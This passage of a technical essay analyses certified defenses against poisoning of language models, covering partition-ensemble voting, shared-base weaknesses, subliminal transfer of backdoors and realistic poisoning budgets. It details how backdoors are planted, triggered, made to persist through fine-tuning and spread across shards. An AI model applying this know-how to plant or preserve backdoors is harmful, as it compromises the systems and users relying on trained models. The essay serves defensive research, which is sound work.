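| Parameters | Prompts with at least one attack in 32 samples | Attack rate per sample | Expected votes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 2.2 |
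| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.2 |

A majority vote would usually suppress the backdoor in the two smaller models, even though no certificate covers it. With the largest, the attacker could often win, because the malicious command is nearly the same string each time while the benign commands can differ. If ten models write the malicious command and the other ten split 4–3–3 among benign commands, the malicious command wins by six votes and is certified against two poisoned records. Coordinated sampling could make this worse. If the 20 models had identical probabilities and shared their random numbers, they would all write the malicious command on about half of the draws, and each time it would be certified against nine poisoned records.

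The attack was much weaker when the trigger was a rare string of symbols, with the 4-billion-parameter model writing the command in 1.8% of samples. In a single training run with this trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the model wrote the command at least once in 32 samples for 1.4% of prompts. But the attack succeeded more often on larger models in every setup, and 4 billion parameters is small by current standards.

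Splitting the fine-tuning data may also help a backdoor survive. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on about 144,000 clean examples, five times over. If those examples were split into 20 parts, each shard model would train on only about 7,000 of them, which might weaken the backdoor less.

An attacker who supplies the base model can prepare a backdoor to withstand the defender's training. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that refines a backdoored model before release, so that the backdoor is more likely to survive a developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

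### What a near-unanimous vote measures

Sharing a pretrained model helps the defender. The shard models start with the same knowledge and habits of phrasing, so their votes match more often. Their output distributions overlap more, so consensus sampling produces an answer more often. But if the models agree because of something they all inherited, 20 matching votes may be little more evidence than one.

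The majority-vote proof still holds when the models' mistakes are not independent, because it requires only that each fine-tuning record affect at most one model. Independence matters when a defender treats agreement among the models as a sign that the answer is correct or free of poison.

A defender can try to measure the base model's contribution by giving it the same prompts as the ensemble. In the tool-calling experiment, the base model chose the right tool 40% of the time and the ensemble 67%, so fine-tuning must have corrected the base model in at least 27% of cases. The votes in the remaining cases could largely reflect the base model.

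For backdoors, this comparison can mislead. Before fine-tuning, Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model wrote the malicious command in at least one of 32 samples for 30% of triggered prompts. After clean fine-tuning, it did so for 92%. They explain that the base had not learned the chat format, so it rarely acted on what it had learned about the trigger. A defender who saw the base behave well and the fine-tuned models misbehave might wrongly blame the fine-tuning data. A better test would be to fine-tune a second, unrelated base on the same shards. If the votes on a prompt changed, the first base probably had a large influence on them.

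Software engineers ran into the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote on the outputs. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version passed 200 acceptance tests and then ran on a million random inputs.

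Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some shared mistakes came from the difficulty of the problem. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases at limited precision. Drawing programmers from two universities didn't prevent shared mistakes, and the shared faults found in a first analysis all involved programs from both.

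*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. The 48 accepted programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for a group of three. So correlated voters can improve reliability against ordinary mistakes, though by less than the independence formula predicts. A backdoor in a shared pretrained model is a harder case, because the attacker can cause the same failure in every model built on it.

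### Near-copies and other shared parts

Anything that all the shard models or their votes depend on can cause the same problem. The shared classifier in a yes-or-no vote is one example.

Near-copies of a document can also reach many shards. Deep Partition Aggregation sends identical records to the same shard, but changing a single character can send a copy to a different one. If 20 websites repost an article with small changes, the copies will land in an average of about 13 of 20 shards. The certificate correctly counts these as 20 records, but a defender who thinks of them as one document will overestimate the protection.

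The defender could hash the name of the website or data supplier instead of the text. All records from one source would then land in the same part, and the budget r would count corrupted sources, however many records each supplied. An attacker could still pretend to be many different sources.

### Synthetic data from one teacher

Developers often use one model, the teacher, to write training data for others. If they divide the teacher's output among 20 shards, the model trained on each shard depends on that teacher. A certificate for this data is computed from the records as the teacher wrote them, but poisoning the teacher could change all of them.

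Filtering the text may not help because of subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They instructed a teacher model to like owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model from the same base, trained on those numbers, also came to prefer owls. In their theoretical account, training on the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights toward the teacher, even when the outputs are unrelated to the trait.

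Backdoors can pass between models this way too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Its student was trained only on number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names from the teacher's training set, 20.2% of prompts with female names the teacher had never trained on, and none of the prompts with male names. If 20 shard models each had a 23.5% chance of responding to the trigger, about five would vote for French on average, usually too few to win. The transfer could be stronger or weaker in another setup. One of the paper's backdoor setups used the teacher's token probabilities and 90,000 sequences, while another used only the sampled numbers and 4.5 million sequences.

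Using a different base for the student reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small students on numbers from teachers with a favorite animal. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students preferred the animal more than any control student did, with a median increase among them of 35 percentage points. When they came from Pythia models with different starting weights and data order, 19% of the students did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead, same-model pairs didn't consistently show stronger transfer of the preference.

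Larger models show a similar gap when the training data is numbers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. After training on them, a Qwen student named cats as its favorite in 57% to 80% of answers, while a Llama student did so in only a few percent. But *Phantom Transfer* found that traits can pass between model families through ordinary prose, which is what most synthetic training data contains.

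### Distilling from several teachers

The consensus method that Narang and colleagues published in July 2026 also defends against such effects. The models fine-tuned on each supplier's data are the teachers, and the new model trained on their joint text is the student. Because the student is a single model, it takes much less compute to run than the ensemble.

The two teachers acquired their hidden preferences for pandas and eagles from number sequences, while other training examples taught both to end answers with a joke. With the rule that falls back on the base model when the teachers disagree, the student ended 86% of its answers with a joke. Its preference for the two animals exceeded the base model's by only 0.55 percentage points in total.

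Narang and colleagues also show why keeping the student close to all the teachers wouldn't be enough. Suppose one teacher doubles a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.20 and another leaves it at 0.10. The best compromise is either an arithmetic average, which gives 0.15, or a rescaled geometric average, which gives at least 0.14, depending on how the developer measures closeness. Either way, the student keeps part of a change that only one supplier caused. The fallback rule instead returns the token's score to 0.10 before rescaling.

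The method assumes that more suppliers teach the useful skill than teach any one unwanted behavior. Narang and colleagues count a supplier as teaching a behavior only if its data makes that behavior more common than in the base model. No supplier counts as teaching a backdoor that is already in the base, so the backdoor doesn't violate the assumption. If the base writes a malicious token with probability 0.50 and three teachers give it 0.48, 0.50 and 0.53, the rule restores 0.50. The student also starts from the same base, so it could keep the backdoor even if none of the new training answers showed it.

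### What could close the gap

One option is to use several unrelated bases. Suppose a defender fine-tunes four models from each of five bases. A poisoned base can then control at most four votes, so b poisoned bases and r poisoned fine-tuning records can change at most 4b + r votes. The answer is safe if

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2(4b + r) + 1

A 20–0 vote is guaranteed to hold against one poisoned base model plus five poisoned records, or two poisoned base models plus one poisoned record. If all the voting models shared a single base model, no vote could guarantee robustness to poisoning of that base.

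This certificate counts poisoned base models rather than poisoned web pages. Developers collect text from the same public web, so one set of documents could enter all five pretraining datasets. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size they tested, so an attacker might not need to adapt the documents to each base model.

Models from different developers also make many of the same ordinary mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on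 average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. These results are a reason not to treat models as independent just because they come from different developers, though they don't show that the models share backdoors.

Using unrelated base models also reduces some of the agreement that made the votes useful. The models would probably word their answers differently, and many split text into tokens differently, which complicates voting on one token at a time. The approach works best for yes-or-no votes and short fixed labels.

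Another option is to pretrain the base model only on trusted data. If the base is clean, the fine-tuning certificate covers all the remaining untrusted records. But somebody has to decide which documents to trust, and the guarantee depends on that decision being right. The poisoned documents that worked best for Hu and colleagues contained no fake chat transcripts for a filter to detect. Restricting the data may also make the base less capable.

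The defender can also extend the proof to pretraining, either by pretraining each shard model from scratch on its own part of the data or by pretraining a shared base with differential privacy. A private base combines well with a partition ensemble, and the resulting guarantee covers poisoning in both stages. For given fine-tuning data and a given prompt, let E be the set of bases from which some attack on at most r fine-tuning records could produce a bad output. Differential privacy limits how much poisoned pretraining sequences can raise the probability of any set of models, including E. But the guarantee also depends on the probability that clean pretraining produces a base in E, and if that probability is very small, nobody can pretrain enough models to measure it.

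## The cost of covering a realistic poisoning budget

A certificate for pretraining data is useful only if its budget covers the number of documents an attacker would really plant. Souly and colleagues give the best estimate of that number. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each training set to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but never worked with 100.

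Half of these models, including all the largest ones, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient use of computing power. The rest, with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, trained on half or twice that amount. Under the 20-token rule, the largest models, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest, with 600 million. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the larger training set and 0.0035% of the smaller one. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger training sets harder to poison.

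Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo learned to switch to German after a trigger in more than 80% of cases once the data contained 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to these runs implies that an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples when the dataset is 100 times larger. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, mattered more. The attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

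Later experiments also found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their percentage of the data, but the number needed varies a lot. *SilentCall* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B 161 times to make a hidden tool call. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the prompt, 90 examples gave an average success rate of 91%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) poisoned adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a fixed model. The attack needed 23 examples to succeed reliably on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 15 on one with 7 billion. Some backdoors also fail for no obvious reason. *ToxScreen* (2026) planted a sentiment-steering backdoor in models with 1, 4, 8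 and 12 billion parameters, but could not do so in models with 7 or 70 billion.

A pretraining backdoor also has to survive the developer's later training, which Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 poisoned documents doesn't account for. They largely removed their own language-switching backdoor by fine-tuning on examples of German questions answered in English. Hu and colleagues tested a rare-string backdoor after agent training, with 32 attempts at each prompt. It fired at least once on 1.4% of prompts when they had planted 2,500 poisoned documents, and on 20% when they had planted about 500,000.

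An attacker also has to publish more poisoned documents than the attack needs, because crawling and filtering remove some of them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that poison posted in public discussion interfaces on websites can reach web-scale training data, and it introduces a way to estimate how much of it gets through. If one comment in ten survived, an attacker would have to post 2,500 comments to get 250 into the data.

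So 250 is near the low end for pretraining. But it is also the smallest attack that anyone has shown to work across this range of sizes, so a pretraining certificate should cover at least that many.

### Pretraining 501 models

By the majority-vote theorem, a budget of 250 requires a lead of 501 votes, so the defender needs at least 501 shard models even if the vote is unanimous. If 90% of the models agree and the rest all vote for the same alternative, the lead is only 80% of the votes and the defender needs 627 models. An altered document can affect two shards, so covering 250 of them requires at least 1,001 models.

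Dividing 260 billion tokens among 501 models leaves about 520 million tokens each. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 26-million-parameter model, which is smaller than the 34-million-parameter guide that Emde and colleagues trained on Shakespeare.

The defender's main problem is that each of the 501 language models is very weak, and a vote among them is unlikely to restore the lost ability. Computing power isn't the problem. Together, the 501 models have about 13 billion parameters, so running all of them takes roughly as much arithmetic as running the single large model. Training them takes about 1/500 as much, because each token passes through only one model, which is 1/500 the size.

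More data helps, because the attacker's 250 documents stay at 250 while every shard grows:

| Training tokens | Tokens per shard model | Parameters per shard model |
|---|---|---|
| 260 billion | 0.52 billion | 26 million |
| 13 trillion | 26 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 130 trillion | 260 billion | 13 billion |

The second row matches the size of the collection behind VaultGemma and gives shard models slightly larger than VaultGemma. That figure is optimistic because it assumes that 250 documents is still the right budget for a developer with 13 trillion tokens, while Souly and colleagues tested only up to 260 billion.

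### Fine-tuning 500 adapters

Fine-tuning is much easier to partition, because the base model already has most of the ability and only has to learn a task from each shard. Ghitu and Wicker trained all 500 adapters for their tool-calling experiment in under two hours on one GPU.

The main burden is the computation needed to use the models. One model without fine-tuning chose a tool in 0.3 seconds, while running all 500 in turn on the same GPU took 150 seconds. Running them in parallel on enough GPUs brings the delay back to 0.3 seconds, but each answer still takes 500 times the computation. Training only the last three layers made the ensemble up to 5.9 times faster, cutting the time to as little as about 25 seconds, but it lowered accuracy by 13 percentage points and the median certified budget by about a third. The speedup presumably comes from all the copies sharing their first 13 layers,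 which the system can compute once per prompt.

Choosing a tool also takes only a short output. In lockstep decoding, the models vote on every token, so all 500 have to finish one token before any can start the next. Ghitu and Wicker consider the hardware this needs infeasible for real-time responses.

For image classifiers trained from scratch, Wang and Feizi reduced the computation by making the shard models narrower. In most layers, computation grows with the square of the layer's width, so they divided the width by √n. In theory, n narrow models then need about as much computation as one wide model. With 16 models, training time fell from 5.3 hours to 2.9. Classifying 50,000 images still took 78 seconds instead of 14 at the larger batch size they tried, partly because the computation in some layers shrinks more slowly. This doesn't work for fine-tuned language models, since every copy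 is as large as the base model.

### Why attacks need more records than the proof assumes

The proof assumes that a single poisoned record can take over a shard model, whereas the attacks above needed between 15 and about 1,000. The table gives rough estimates of how many poisoned records an attacker would need to take over a majority of 11 models in an ensemble of 20, whose certificate covers at most ten records. An attacker can target just 11 shards if they know the hash function, but otherwise has to spread the poison over all 20.

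| Attack | Records per model | Aimed at 11 shards | Spread over 20 shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model | 15 | 165 | 300 |
| Prompt-length trigger | 90 | 990 | 1,800 |
| Gibberish, in pretraining | 250 | 2,750 | 5,000 |
| Hidden tool call | 1,000 | 11,000 | 20,000 |

Nobody has measured these totals. They are based on the assumptions that a shard model is as hard to poison as the model in the original experiment and that all the captured models write the same thing. If the honest votes split among different wordings, fewer than 11 captured models could win the vote. Some backdoors also need very little poisoned data. The trigger that Wang and Feizi planted in an image ensemble worked 23% of the time with an average of two poisoned images per shard.

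The most relevant test on text is the one in which Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with backdoor D. These are some of the results at a sampling temperature of 0.8:

| Model | Target | Attack success, single model | Attack success, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Tesla | 48.9% | 5.7% |
| OLMo-1B | Trump | 47.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Immigration | 40.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma2-2B | Tesla | 13.3% | 1.1% |

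The ensemble did better in all 24 comparisons (three models, four targets and two temperatures). With 10% of all records poisoned, about 10% of every shard is poisoned too. Each OLMo shard model trained for 250 steps on batches of 80, so it saw roughly 2,000 poisoned examples. By the estimates above, that should have been enough to compromise all 20 models, so the usual explanation, that clean models outvote the poisoned ones, can't be right here.

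One possible explanation is that a vote suppresses anything the models do less than half the time. If each of 20 models independently wrote "Tesla" at some position 35% of the time, 11 or more would do so together only about 5% of the time. The same effect would help a stronger attack, because if each model wrote "Tesla" 70% of the time, the majority would write it 95% of the time.

The shard models' shorter training may also explain some of the protection. The single model took 5,000 steps, 20 times as many as each shard model, and may have learned the backdoor better. Comparing the ensemble with one of its own shard models would show how much of the protection came from voting.

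### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Could a better defense certify many more records from the same data? Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, suggest that there is a limit. Suppose that even the most efficient learning method needs m clean records to get a particular prediction right. Then, they conjecture, no defense that trains on N records can tolerate more than about

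N / m

poisoned ones, up to a constant factor, and still be accurate.

Intuitively, if N/m records are poisoned, a random sample of m records contains one of them on average, so a learner is no longer guaranteed enough clean data. For example, if a training set is spread evenly over 1,000 unrelated questions, only one record in 1,000 bears on any given question, and an attacker who replaces those records controls the answer. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for this kind of memorization and for two other simplified classification problems. It remains unproved in general, and applying it to free text is an extrapolation.

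Partition ensembles already come close to the limit. A defender can split N records into N/m shards, where m is the smallest number of records that lets each model be right more often than not. The correct answer's lead is then a fixed fraction of the N/m votes, and so is the certified budget. The tool-calling ensemble fits this well. It split 50,000 records into shards of 100, so N/m is 500, and its median certified budget was 249.

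If the conjecture is right, certifying a larger budget requires models that learn from less data. Wang and colleagues tested this on images by also training each shard model on automatically altered copies of its pictures. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half the data, which allowed twice as many shards and roughly doubled the certified budget. On a set of traffic signs, the certified budget more than tripled.

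For language models, starting from a pretrained base has a similar effect, which is why 100 examples per shard were enough. Pretraining starts from scratch, so it doesn't get this benefit. If the smallest useful model has 600 million parameters and needs 12 billion tokens, then 260 billion tokens are enough to train 21 models, which can certify robustness to at most ten poisoned documents. If the conjecture holds, other defenses could improve on that only by a constant factor.

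The number of poisoned documents a partition ensemble can tolerate grows with the size of the training set. This doesn't conflict with the finding that 250 documents are enough to poison a model at any scale, because that finding is about ordinary training, which doesn't limit the influence of a document.

### Certificates that look inside the shard models

A defender could also drop the assumption that one poisoned record is enough to control a model's vote. Suppose 20 models vote 13 to 7. The ordinary certificate covers two poisoned records, because switching three votes produces a tie. If the defender could prove that switching the vote of any model in the majority takes at least 15 poisoned records, a tie would require at least 45, and the certificate would cover 44.

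Mohgaonkar and colleagues do this for attacks that change only the labels of training images. They use very wide neural networks, which in the mathematical limit of infinite width behave like much simpler models. In the simplest case, with two classes labelled +1 and −1, the network's prediction is the sign of

Σ_i y_i · Q_i

where y_i is the label of training image i and Q_i measures how similar that image is to the test image. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current prediction, one after another, until the sign changes. Counting those flips gives the exact number needed to change one model's vote. A second calculation then finds the cheapest combination of votes for the attacker to change.

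For the CIFAR-10 images it classified correctly, an ensemble of 10 models certified a median of 219 label flips. The ordinary certificate can't exceed 5 for 10 models. Splitting the same data among 1,000 models lowered the median to 173, because each smaller part was easier to corrupt. In another test, a single model trained on all the data had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips. When the defender can calculate how robust each model is, dividing the data into many parts can weaken the overall guarantee.

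Nothing comparable exists for language models. Real networks have finite width, and an attacker can rewrite a whole text record. Another method tracks how far poisoned records could push the weights of an ordinary network during training, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that its bounds become too loose to be useful after a few training steps. Even a proof that every shard model withstands only 14 poisoned records would let a 20–0 vote certify 149 records instead of nine.

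### Distilling the ensemble into one model

The defender would no longer need to run many models if it could distill the ensemble, meaning train a single student model on the ensemble's answers. Whether the certificate still holds depends on how the defender distills it.

Let x₁, …, x_M be the prompts used for distillation, and let r_j be the certified budget of the ensemble's answer to x_j. The student trains on the pairs (x_j, F_D(x_j)). If r is no larger than any of the r_j, then every dataset D′ within the budget leads to exactly the same answers, and so to the same training set for the student. Writing S_D for the student, this gives

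S_D′(x) = S_D(x) for every D′ with |D △ D′| ≤ r and every prompt x

The guarantee covers all prompts, including triggered ones that were never among the x_j, whereas the ensemble's own certificates must be recomputed for every prompt. If the student's training is random, the two students have the same probability distribution rather than being identical, so poisoning still has no effect.

The proof requires that the prompts and the student's starting model not depend on the untrusted data, and that the student learn only from the winning answers. Developers often distill from a teacher's full probabilities because these carry more information, but one poisoned record can shift the ensemble's average probabilities on every prompt and so change every training example.

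Every answer also has to be certified, which is the hardest condition to meet. Ghitu and Wicker's OLMo-1B ensemble had a first token certified against one poisoned record on 94.6% of prompts. At that rate, about 540 of 10,000 answers would have an uncertified first token.

Discarding uncertified answers doesn't fully solve this, because poisoning can affect which answers the defender discards. Suppose the defender keeps answers with a budget of at least 5 and wants a guarantee for r = 2. Two poisoned records can lower an answer's budget from 6 to 4 and so remove an example that the clean ensemble would have kept. The student's training set is safe only if no answer has a budget from 3 to 6. With hundreds of shard models, tool names and other short fixed answers could plausibly meet this condition because most votes on them are nearly unanimous, but long prose almost certainly couldn't.

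If some answers remain uncertified, poisoning may have altered the student's training data, and the defender would need a second certificate to bound the effect of those changes. In practice the risk may be smaller than one would expect from the number of changes, because when the trusted prompts contain no trigger, the student is never trained on the trigger paired with the bad output. The attacker would have to pass the backdoor on through answers to ordinary prompts, as in the experiments on subliminal learning.
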